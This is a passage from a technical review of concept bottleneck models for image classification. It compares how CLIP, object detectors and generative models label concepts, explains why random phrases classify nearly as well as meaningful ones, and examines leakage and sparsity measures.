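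The concept layer copies CLIP's mistakes, and LF-CBM's last filter can't catch them because it measures agreement with CLIP. The network may also lack the features needed to detect a concept. For example, a network trained to identify species may have discarded details that don't help tell them apart. If a concept depends on those details, the layer has to approximate it from features that tend to occur with it.

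### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM replaces CLIP's similarities with yes-or-no labels. Srivastava and colleagues obtain them from Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes an image and a list of phrases. It returns boxes around the places where it finds a match, each with a phrase and a confidence. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model writes a list of concepts for each class, following LF-CBM's procedure.
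2. Grounding DINO searches each training photo for the concepts on the list for that photo's class.
3. VLG-CBM discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. A concept with a remaining box gets the label 1 for that photo, and every other concept gets 0.
4. Concepts without a box in any training photo drop out of the set.
5. A concept layer learns to predict the labels from an image network's features, and a sparse final layer then learns the classes from the concept scores.

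The loss for the concept layer is binary cross-entropy. If the layer gives a concept the probability p and the label is o, the loss is

−[o · log p + (1 − o) · log(1 − p)].

When the detector has found a black cap (o = 1), a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and one of 0.2 gives 1.61. Srivastava and colleagues also crop images to a randomly chosen box and train the layer to predict only that box's concept, which should discourage it from relying on the background. However, a crop of the head chosen for its black cap may also show a yellow bill, and the label for the bill would then be 0.

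The boxes are an advantage because a person can look at one and judge whether it contains a black cap. The zeros are less reliable, because a zero can mean that the concept is absent, that the detector missed it or that nobody looked for it.

The third possibility comes from the second step. Suppose the language model lists a hooked bill for the Laysan albatross but not for the sooty albatross. Grounding DINO is then not prompted to detect hooked bills in photos of the sooty albatross, so they all get a 0 for that concept, even when the bill is visible. To predict these concept labels correctly, the concept layer must learn to distinguish the two species, and its score for "hooked bill" becomes partly a score for "Laysan albatross". The class label has therefore leaked into the concept score before the final layer is trained. Shi and colleagues use a different detector, OWLv2, but also prompt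 it only with the concepts listed for the photo's own class.

### Answers and descriptions from a generative model

Debole and colleagues built a simple baseline by asking LLaVA, a generative vision-language model, whether each training photo contained each concept, then training a concept layer on the answers. If LLaVA still gave no clear yes or no after a second prompt, they recorded a no. The question, shown in their appendix, also included the photo's true class, so LLaVA could answer "yes" to "white belly" from what it had learned about the species, without using the photo.

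*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents LangCBM, in which a vision-language model writes a text describing the concepts in a photo. A small extraction step turns the text into concept values, and a light classifier predicts the label from them. The vision-language model learns the task from examples, with optional reinforcement learning afterwards. The paper reports competitive accuracy on both concepts and labels, and high accuracy after people correct the concepts. The text is easy to read and edit. But if the text for a bird photo doesn't mention a crest, the bird may have none or the model may have left it out. The model can also write a fluent description of a crest that isn't there.

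*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) drops the concept set. Its method classifies a caption of the photo, then takes the words that the text classifier relied on as the concepts. This avoids applying a fixed list to photos it doesn't fit, but a false caption still leads to a false explanation.

Another way to handle unreliable answers is to estimate their uncertainty and account for it during training. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this for concept labels written by a language model, with statistical guarantees on the estimates.

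### The same concepts for every method

Published accuracies can't show which method detects concepts best, because the methods also use different concept sets. Debole and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by giving LaBo, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM the concepts that human annotators had used for three datasets. They also trained the LLaVA baseline and an ordinary CBM, the latter on the human labels.

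| Dataset | Images | Concepts | What the model must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | rendered scenes with one object | 42, such as "red wall" and "cube shaped object" | whether the object is a red pill |
| CelebA | faces of celebrities | 39, such as "bangs" and "wearing necktie" | gender |
| CUB | birds | 112, such as "striped breast" | 200 species |

Because the concepts come from the annotators' vocabulary, each one has a human label to check against, and invented concepts such as a bird's Mohs hardness can't affect the result. To keep the lists equal, Debole and colleagues switched off the two LF-CBM filters that remove concepts CLIP or the concept layer handles badly. This makes the comparison cleaner but removes a safeguard that LF-CBM normally has.

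They first checked the annotations themselves. Each cell gives precision, then recall, averaged over the concepts.

| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Debole and colleagues suggest that the models struggle with Shapes3d because its artificial images differ from their training data. That is plausible, since recognising a red wall should be easy. The excellent results on CUB may arise because some models were given information about the species. The human labels there appear to be species-wide, since Debole and colleagues say they are sufficient to identify the species, which the original per-photo labels are not. If so, an annotator that receives the species name has a large advantage. LLaVA received it in the prompt, and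 Grounding DINO had a similar advantage if it searched only for concepts listed for the right species, as in the original VLG-CBM. CLIP received no information about the species.

### Measuring the quality of the concept scores

Debole and colleagues then trained the classifiers and measured four properties of their concept scores. One is concept accuracy, the agreement between the scores and the human labels, which they report as an area under a curve (AUC).

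Their measure of leakage asks whether the scores predict the label better than the true concept values do. They sort the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. Using only the first concept, then the first two and so on up to all k, they train one classifier on the model's scores and another on the human labels. Each classifier gets an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The leakage is

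LEAK = Σ max(F1_model − F1_human, 0) / (k · Z),

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers trained on human labels. As an invented example with three concepts, suppose those classifiers reach 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the ones trained on the model's scores reach 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. The positive gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, Z is 0.33, and the leakage is 0.3. In a check with simulated data, random scores gave 0.02 and scores that mostly encoded the label gave 0.96.

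Disentanglement is 1 if each score carries information about a single true concept and 0 if it carries equal information about all of them. For score i,

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · log_k Pᵢⱼ,

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the score's importance that goes to predicting true concept j. With 42 concepts, a value of 0.28 corresponds to a score whose importance is spread evenly over about 15 of them. The last measure, impurity, compares the relations between the learned concepts with those between the true ones, and lower is better.

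The table gives averages over five runs. The ROC column comes from *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same team. It retested the same methods but left out the LLaVA baseline.

| Dataset | Model | Label F1 | Concept AUC | Concept ROC (2026) | Leakage | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
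| | LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | 0.17 | – | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| | LLaVA baseline | 0.95 | 0.51 | – | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
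| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | LLaVA baseline | 0.66 | 0.43 | – | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

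The figures in the first AUC column look more like the area under a precision–recall curve than the area under the ROC curve, the measure Debole and colleagues name. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a photo with the concept scores higher than a photo without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so a value of 0.25 would mean that the scores usually rank photos the wrong way round. For a precision–recall curve, guessing gives the share of positive labels (14% to 22% on these datasets). If that is the measure used, most of the methods detect concepts somewhat better than chance, which fits most of the 2026 figures.

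### Good labels from poor concepts

Label accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. On CelebA, every method predicts gender at least as well as the CBM with human labels, although their concepts are much less accurate. On CUB, VLG-CBM detects the concepts far better than LF-CBM but is worse at identifying the species, with an F1 of 0.60 against 0.68. Higher concept accuracy goes with higher label accuracy on Shapes3d but with lower label accuracy on CelebA.

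The measures of concept quality tend to agree with each other. In the version published in *Machine Learning*, Debole and colleagues compared 75 trained models and found a rank correlation of 0.86 between concept accuracy and disentanglement. Label F1 and leakage had a correlation of 0.64 overall and 0.97 on CUB. The 75 models are five runs each of 15 combinations of method and dataset, so they provide less evidence than 75 independent models would. The leakage measure also depends on how well the scores predict the label, so some correlation with label F1 is built in.

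LF-CBM's scores have nearly the same accuracy as CLIP's own annotations, which have AUCs of 0.30, 0.38 and 0.25 on the three datasets. The projection therefore reproduces CLIP's annotations as intended, including their mistakes. In contrast, Grounding DINO's annotations on CUB have an AUC of 0.98, but the VLG-CBM trained on them reaches only 0.79. For LLaVA, the AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.43. These drops would be expected if the species name helped the annotators, since the trained model doesn't receive it.

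Telling the annotator the class may also explain some of the leakage. On CelebA, LLaVA's prompt revealed the person's gender, which was the label to predict, and the resulting model had a leakage of 0.99. VLG-CBM, whose standard procedure also uses the class, had 0.92, while LaBo and LF-CBM, whose scores come from CLIP alone, had about half as much. The low leakage on CUB is harder to interpret. If the human labels are the same for every bird of a species, they already nearly identify the species, so the model's scores can't do much better.

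### Telling a bad concept from bad detection

Debole and colleagues' comparison isolates concept detection, because every method uses the same concepts and only the scores differ. It is an imperfect test of how detection affects the label, because LaBo was the only model on CUB without an image network trained on birds. Debole and colleagues consider this the reason for LaBo's low label F1.

In the 2026 follow-up, which holds more constant, Debole and colleagues kept the annotators' vocabulary and CLIP's image vectors but used a few human labels instead of comparing those vectors with text. Their method, VH-CBM, uses a Gaussian process to predict a concept for a new photo from labelled photos with similar vectors. When values exclude one another, such as "red" and "blue" for the same object, a higher probability for one lowers the probability of the other. The table gives the F1 for concepts,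 and "340 photos" means that people labelled concepts on 340 training photos.

| Method | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| LF-CBM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary CBM, 340 photos | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 photos | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary CBM, all photos | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

On Shapes3d, labelling 0.7% of the training images was enough to raise the F1 from 0.56 to 0.91. LaBo and VH-CBM both use CLIP's image vectors, so the vectors must contain much more information about the concepts than comparing them with text reveals. For these concepts, the weak point is matching words to images, and rewriting the concept set might not have helped much. The gain on CUB is harder to interpret, because a detector trained on labels that are the same for every image of a species can score well by recognising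 the species rather than the concept.

Bad concepts are harder to isolate, because the test has to exclude the detector. Yang and colleagues' factuality ratings come close to doing this, since they don't depend on CLIP's scores for the photos. Groundability doesn't separate bad concepts from detector errors. People may reject CLIP's best matches because the concept is bad or because CLIP chose the wrong photos. Saralajew and colleagues' classifiers used only people's attribute labels for CUB, so a detector can't have caused their low accuracy.

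When an experiment swaps one concept set for another but still uses CLIP to score the concepts, as in LaBo's comparison of selected and random phrases, a new phrase can raise accuracy either because it describes the class better or because CLIP responds to it more reliably. Filters can also confuse a poor concept with one that the image model fails to recognize, as when LF-CBM removed "legs" from its CIFAR-10 set. VLG-CBM would likewise remove a good concept if Grounding DINO never detected it.

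Label accuracy can hide both faults. With the annotators' 112 concepts for CUB, LaBo's label F1 was only 0.27. The original LaBo, with about 10,000 GPT-3 phrases, identified 81.9% of the birds correctly. The two versions also differ in their CLIP models and training, so the number of concepts can't account for the whole gap. Still, Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer list gives the classifier more information about the label, even when the concepts mean little. Srivastava and colleagues support this suspicion by proving that a large enough concept layer with random weights can match any linear classifier trained directly on the image features.

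## Why random words can classify almost as well as real concepts

The proof by Srivastava and colleagues about random concept layers explains a result that Yan and colleagues published a year earlier. Yan's group scored bird photos against phrases that had nothing to do with birds and trained a linear final layer on the scores. With enough of these phrases, the classifier identified the species in CUB nearly as well as one that used GPT-3's concepts.

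### Nonsense phrases on CUB

Yan and colleagues made each random concept by drawing one to five words from the entire English vocabulary, which could give a phrase like "teapot ledger swiftly" (an invented example). CLIP compares the phrase with each photo as usual, so the scores still depend on the photo even though the words don't describe it.

The experiments used ViT-B/32, a version of CLIP whose vectors contain 512 numbers. With 512 concepts, random words did about as well as GPT-3's concepts. Halving the number to 256 lowered accuracy only slightly, but with 64 the accuracy of random words dropped sharply. The table gives the exact figures for very small and very large sets.

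| Dataset | 4 random | 4 from GPT-3 | 512 random | 512 from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.4% | 13.0% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 60.3% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 77.4% | 77.6% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 5.1% | 13.4% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet (397 animal classes) | 3.8% | 8.8% | 75.1% | 75.8% |

With four concepts, a classifier using GPT-3's phrases is about five times as accurate on CUB as one using random phrases. With 512, it is 2.9 points more accurate on CUB and less than one point more accurate on the other four datasets.

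Yan and colleagues also tested relevant but repetitive phrases, made by putting one to three random colours before the word "wings", as in "red wings" or "yellow wings". In small sets, these phrases did better than random words because wing colour separates some species. In large sets they did worse, because hundreds of phrases about wing colour all measure much the same thing, while random words differ from one another.

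### Rebuilding the image from its scores

A concept score measures how far the image vector extends in the direction of the phrase's vector. A single score gives little information about the image, but scores along enough different directions determine the whole image vector.

The two-number vectors from the earlier CLIP example show how. The image was at (0.6, 0.8), and the two texts, at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), had scores of s₁ = 0.96 and s₂ = 0. Given the text vectors, the scores are enough to recover the image:

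x₁ = (s₁ + s₂) / 1.6 = 0.6 and x₂ = (s₁ − s₂) / 1.2 = 0.8.

This calculation doesn't use the words themselves, so two nonsense phrases with the same vectors as "black wingtips" and "red belly" would work equally well. A linear classifier that works directly on the image, with weights of 2 and 1, gives a total of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Weights of 2.083 and 0.417 on the two scores give the same total as that classifier for every image. Training can find such weights directly, so the final layer doesn't need to reconstruct the image first.

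Yan and colleagues conjecture that random words work because their CLIP vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. Scores along 512 perpendicular directions preserve everything in a vector of 512 numbers. Directions that aren't perpendicular also work in principle, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others, but similar directions are harder to use. The vectors for "red wings" and "yellow wings" are close together, so most of the information they give about the image lies in the small difference between their scores, and the final layer needs very large weights to use it. This is probably why the colour phrases did worse.

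### How much random concepts lose

Srivastava and colleagues worked out how the loss depends on the number of concepts. Let z be an image's feature vector, with d numbers. A random concept layer computes k scores from it as W z, where every entry of the matrix W comes from a standard normal distribution. Let f(z) = wᵀz + b be any linear classifier that works directly on the features. The best linear function of the k scores approximates f with an expected squared error E(k), where

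E(k) ≤ λmax · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d, and E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d.

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector w, and λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the features' variance in the direction in which they vary most.

In the proof, the k rows of W are random directions that span a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space. The final layer can reproduce only the part of w that lies in this subspace. On average, that part contains a share k/d of the squared length of w, so 1 − k/d is lost. The resulting error depends on how much the images vary along the lost directions, and that variance is at most λmax. Once k reaches d, the directions span the whole space and nothing is lost.

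For CLIP vectors with d = 512, the bound works out as follows.

| Random concepts (k) | 1 − k/d | Upper bound on the expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 · λmax‖w‖² |
| 256 | 0.5 | 0.5 · λmax‖w‖² |
| 512 | 0 | 0 |

With 32 random concepts, the bound rules out hardly any error, which is consistent with the poor accuracy of small random sets. With 256, it still allows an error of half of λmax‖w‖², although Yan and colleagues found little loss of accuracy at that size. The two results are compatible because the bound is pessimistic: it assumes the images vary as much in every direction as in the most variable one. A classifier can also get its totals somewhat wrong and still predict the right label, as long as the correct class still has the highest total.

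The theorem assumes that both layers are linear and that the final layer can give any weight to any score, so it doesn't cover models with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It also assumes random Gaussian weights, whereas CLIP's text vectors come from a trained network. Finally, it describes the best possible final layer, but a real one learns from limited data, such as CUB's roughly 30 training photos per species. That may be why GPT-3's concepts kept a small lead on CUB with 512 concepts, where the theorem gives an error of zero.

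Schmalwasser and colleagues show that fewer than d random concepts can be enough. Feature vectors may contain hundreds of numbers, but earlier studies suggest that the vectors of real images occupy a region with far fewer dimensions. Suppose that this region is flat and has m dimensions, and let the columns of a matrix U be the m directions that span it. If P is the random matrix and s = P a are the scores, then m or more scores are enough to recover the feature vector a exactly:

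a = U (PU)⁺ s,

where (PU)⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes the multiplication by PU. A final layer that combines this step with the weights of the original classifier reproduces all its predictions. If the images in a dataset varied in only 100 of 512 directions, 100 random concepts would therefore lose nothing.

For curved regions, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives the number of random projections needed to preserve the distances between points. This number grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. However, the final classifier may then have to be non-linear to use the preserved information.

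In tests on CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck as the number of random concepts grew, and the features became easier to reconstruct from the concept scores. Trained concept layers, with concepts from GPT-3, ConceptNet or an annotated image collection, were only slightly more accurate than random layers of the same size.

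### When the choice of concepts stops mattering

As the comparison with the linear probe showed, a linear final layer on top of CLIP's scores is itself a linear classifier on the image vector. Tapli and colleagues point out that the same is true of LF-CBM, even though it trains its concept layer and final layer one after the other, because the two layers' matrices, W_c and W_f, combine into a single matrix W = W_f W_c. To illustrate this, they built linear CBMs for ImageNet100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was above 85% whether the concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law.

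Their conclusion that the concepts in such a model are mathematically redundant, and that its behaviour doesn't depend on them, is too general. The product W is always a single matrix, but the concepts limit which matrix it can be, because the weights for each class must be a weighted sum of the concept vectors. The choice of concepts makes no difference to what the classifier can compute only when these vectors span the whole feature space and the final layer can combine them freely. Tapli and colleagues' set of 2,500 random strings was large enough for this, since their ResNet-50 supplies 2,048 features.

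The published models differ in whether they have enough concepts to span the space.

| Model | Concepts | Features | Enough concepts to span the feature space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo on CUB | 10,000 | 768 | yes |
| LF-CBM on ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 | yes, but each class uses only 25 to 35 |
| LF-CBM on CUB | 211 | 512 | no |
| LM4CV on CUB | 32 | 512 | no |

LM4CV uses only 32 concepts, which limits the rank of W to 32. Two photos with the same 32 scores must get the same label, however much they differ in the other 480 dimensions, so the choice of concepts determines which differences the classifier can use. This limit doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the concepts are good. A linear classifier for 200 species has only 200 weight vectors, so 200 ideally chosen concepts could reproduce it exactly, while it may take 512 random concepts to do the same.

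LaBo has no such limit on rank, but it requires the weights for each class to be positive and add up to one. It can still imitate a linear probe in principle, because adding the same vector to the weights of every class doesn't change how the classes rank. The final layer can therefore give every class the same average of the concepts, then shift each class's weights slightly in the direction the probe would use.

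A limit on the number of non-zero weights is a stronger safeguard. Each class can then use only a few concepts, and a few random directions are unlikely to be the ones that distinguish it from other classes. On CIFAR-10, Srivastava and colleagues found that a random concept layer came close to the best accuracy when each class could use many concepts. With an average of five per class, its accuracy fell to 67.6%. They call this average the number of effective concepts (NEC) and compare CBMs at the same NEC.

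The safeguard works better with some image networks than others. With five concepts per class on CUB, a random concept layer reached 25.4% accuracy using CLIP's features, but 68.9% using features from a ResNet-18 trained on CUB. A network trained to name the species has presumably already grouped the photos by species, so a few random directions are enough to tell many of the groups apart. Tapli and colleagues instead made the concept layer non-linear, after which irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points.

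### Leakage

Random words are the extreme case of leakage. A phrase like "teapot ledger swiftly" doesn't describe a bird, so any information its score carries about the species is leaked. Real concepts can leak too. CLIP's score for "hooked bill" may vary with the bird's colour or the background as well as the bill, and several hundred such scores can preserve almost all the information in the image vector. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the classifier recognises a bird by its bill.

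Much of the information lies in the scores of concepts that fit the photo poorly. In another test on CUB, Yan and colleagues kept only the 32 highest scores for each photo and set the rest to zero. Accuracy was 49.4%, and 49.0% when they replaced the 32 scores with ones. With all the scores for 512 GPT-3 concepts, it was 67.6%. Exact scores for hundreds of phrases, including those that hardly apply, are therefore much more useful to the classifier than a list of the 32 that fit best. An explanation that lists only the best-matching concepts leaves this information out.

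Leakage can occur with only a few concepts if the concept labels already reveal the class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested VLG-CBM after replacing every concept name with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". Each species kept its own list of concepts, and the word "bird" made the object detector more likely to find a match. Because VLG-CBM searches each training photo only for the concepts listed for its species, the concept layer can learn to recognise a species under a meaningless name. In the paper's examples, one or two of these concepts were enough for a correct prediction, so even a short explanation can depend on leakage.

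Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish leakage, which concerns what the final layer learns from the concept scores, from faithfulness, which concerns whether the concept layer produces the right scores. They tested faithfulness on Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image shows one object with a known shape, colour and texture that together determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. They compared the usual trained final layer with a fixed rule that assigns the correct class whenever the concepts are correct.

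| Source of the concept labels | Accuracy with trained final layer | Accuracy with fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% of them randomly wrong | 100% | 98% |
| LF-CBM with CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| LF-CBM with DINOv3, a newer image model | 100% | 78% |
| VLG-CBM with Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Random guessing would give 2.8% accuracy. The trained final layer makes every model look nearly perfect because it learns how the scores relate to the classes, whatever the scores are named. The fixed rule assumes that each score measures the concept it is named after, so it fails when the scores don't match their names. VLG-CBM would probably do better on photos, since Grounding DINO was trained on natural images and performed poorly on plain shapes against a white background.

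Leakage can occur even when the concept layer makes no errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the concept layer on correct labels from the same kind of images, and it made no concept errors, but they still detected leakage into the trained final layer using an established measure. A score that is always on the correct side of the yes/no threshold can still vary in ways that reveal something else about the image.

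### Random text in zero-shot classification

Random text can also help CLIP with zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without any training on the task. The explanation must be different, because zero-shot classification has no final layer that could learn to rebuild the image vector.

Menon and Vondrick introduced the method that led to this finding in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022). GPT-3 lists the features of each class, and each feature goes into a prompt together with the class name, such as "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". The score of class c for an image x is the average similarity over all its prompts,

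score(c) = (1/n) · Σ cos(x, t(c, d)),

where d runs over the n descriptions of the class and t(c, d) is CLIP's vector for the prompt with class name c and description d. The class with the highest average wins. The method appears to explain its predictions, since one can see which descriptions fit the image best.

Every prompt in this method contains the class name, which accounts for most of the accuracy, so the method isn't a concept bottleneck. When Yan and colleagues tested CLIP on Flower-102, it identified 60.2% of the images using the class names alone, but only 9.8% using GPT-3's descriptions without the names.

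Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested whether the meaning of the descriptions contributes to accuracy. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the class name but replaces the descriptions with 30 random strings, half made of words ("foot loud") and half of characters ("jmhj, !J#m"). The table shows the average accuracy over eight datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
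|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of the class | 58.56% |
| Random strings | 58.57% |
| Random selection of GPT-3's descriptions, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |
| Broad category word | 58.96% |
| Broad category word and random strings | 59.47% |
| Broad category word, random strings and GPT-3's descriptions | 60.21% |

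The random strings improve on plain CLIP by about 1.2 points, as much as GPT-3's descriptions do. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions do better than the strings by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. The vector for a single prompt reflects both the class and the wording around its name. Averaging many prompts cancels out some of the effect of the wording and gives a more reliable vector for the class. Radford and colleagues had used the same effect in CLIP by averaging 80 hand-written phrases per class.

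To test whether the meaning of the descriptions explains the gain over plain CLIP, Roth and colleagues scored each class by its best-matching description instead of the average. Over 11 datasets, accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%. They argue that if meaning were responsible for the gain, the best match should have helped too. The test isn't conclusive, because taking the maximum also favours any class with one description that happens to fit many images. But another result supports their argument. Giving every class the same random selection of descriptions preserved two thirds of the gain, although shared descriptions contain no information specific to a class.

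Wrong descriptions can still lower accuracy. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists of descriptions between classes, average accuracy fell below that of plain CLIP. The largest drop was on satellite images, from 43.3% to 33.6%. On the bird dataset CUB, however, accuracy was 52.5% with either the right or the wrong species' descriptions, so CLIP seems to have made little use of what GPT-3 wrote about each species.

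The best result came from combining GPT-3's descriptions, random strings and a broad category word, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle". GPT-3 also chose the category words, which help with ambiguous names such as "boxer" (a dog or an athlete). The combination reached 60.21% accuracy, 1.6 points more than random strings alone, and over half of this gain came from the satellite images. Adding the descriptions to the random strings and category words raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered it slightly on birds and food.

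GPT-3's descriptions also changed more of CLIP's individual predictions than random strings did, correcting some errors and introducing others. Roth and colleagues therefore consider descriptions and random strings complementary, but they don't think meaning fully explains the difference, and they see the descriptions as partly another form of structured noise. They recommend random strings as a check on any method that adds text from a language model, since the strings take almost no effort to produce. Wang and Paschke use a similar control for CBMs, comparing their concept sets with random phrases from a list of English words.

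## Measuring what the concept set contributes

With several hundred concept phrases, a linear classifier can be accurate regardless of what the phrases mean, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a concept set is good. Researchers have tried to make accuracy depend on the concepts by limiting how many each class may use, or by adding a non-linear step to the concept layer. They have also tried scoring a concept set before training a classifier on it. All of these methods can separate sensible concepts from nonsense, but only under some conditions.

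### Counting the concepts behind each class

Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the final layer. For C classes and k concepts,

NEC(W) = (1/C) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0],

where i runs over the classes, j runs over the concepts, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. The term 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0] is 1 if the weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise. The table shows an invented final layer with three classes and four concepts.

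| Concept | White pelican | Arctic tern | Horned lark |
|---|---|---|---|
| black wingtips | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| huge yellow bill | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| black cap | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| black horns | 0 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| Non-zero weights | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The NEC is (2 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 2. If all twelve weights were non-zero, it would be 4.

To reach a chosen NEC, Srivastava and colleagues start with a penalty strong enough to make almost every weight zero, then relax it step by step. They take the solution closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the average matches the target. In the example, deleting the −0.4 weight would lower the NEC to 1.67. Because the limit applies to the average, a class can exceed it. In their VLG-CBMs for CUB and Places365 with an NEC of 5, most classes have about five non-zero weights and a few have more.

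They report accuracy at an NEC of 5, on the grounds that a person can easily check five concepts. They also report the average accuracy over NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

### Accuracy with five concepts per class

The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5, using image features from CLIP-RN50, one of the smaller versions of CLIP. The random layer's weights are untrained, so its concepts have no meaning.

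| Concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.55% | 29.52% | 18.04% | 25.37% |
| LM4CV | 53.72% | 14.64% | 3.77% | 3.63% |
| LaBo | 78.69% | 44.82% | 24.27% | 41.97% |
| LF-CBM | 84.05% | 56.52% | 52.88% | 31.35% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.55% | 65.73% | 59.74% | 60.38% |

The methods' accuracies look much closer without a common limit. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares all four on CUB with the same version of CLIP. LF-CBM reached 58.6%, LM4CV 65.6%, LaBo 66.8% and VLG-CBM 68.0%, compared with 67.4% for the linear probe.

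The random layer shows how much accuracy is possible without meaningful concepts. On ImageNet, LF-CBM beats the random layer by 35 points and LaBo beats it by 6. On CUB, LaBo has the larger lead, at 17 points to LF-CBM's 6. LaBo may benefit on CUB from having 10,000 concepts to choose from, while LF-CBM has about 200. NEC does not account for this difference in pool size. But pool size can't be the whole explanation, because LaBo also has far more concepts than LF-CBM on ImageNet, where its lead is smaller.

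The image network matters even more. With a ResNet-18 trained to classify CUB's birds, the random layer reached 68.91% accuracy at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.51% for LF-CBM. VLG-CBM reached 75.79%, so its lead over the random layer was 7 points, down from 35 with CLIP's features. Part of the random layer's advantage over LF-CBM may come from its 512 outputs, more than twice the number of LF-CBM's concepts.

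An accuracy of 53.51% with five concepts per class would look respectable for 200 species without the random layer's result for comparison. A low NEC is therefore informative only alongside a random control that uses the same image network.

### The price of a sparse final layer

LF-CBM's results show how much a limit on the weights reduces accuracy. The first two columns of results in the table come from Oikarinen and colleagues. The last comes from Srivastava and colleagues, who retrained LF-CBM with the same kinds of image network.

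| Dataset | No limit | 25 to 35 weights per class | 5 weights per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.50% | 86.40% | 84.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.93% | 65.13% | 56.52% |
| CUB | 74.25% | 74.31% | 53.51% |
| ImageNet | 74.09% | 71.95% | 60.30% |

On ImageNet, cutting the concepts per class from thousands to about 30 lowers accuracy by two points, and cutting them further, to five, lowers it by nearly twelve more. On CUB, the first cut does not lower accuracy, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to overfitting in the unrestricted layer, but the second lowers it by 21 points.

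Some of the lost accuracy may have come from leaked information that the classifier should never have used. Some may also have come from real visual evidence, since telling one sparrow from thirty similar birds can take more than five features. Limiting NEC restricts both and can't show how much of each the classifier lost.

### Whether the limit is fair to LM4CV

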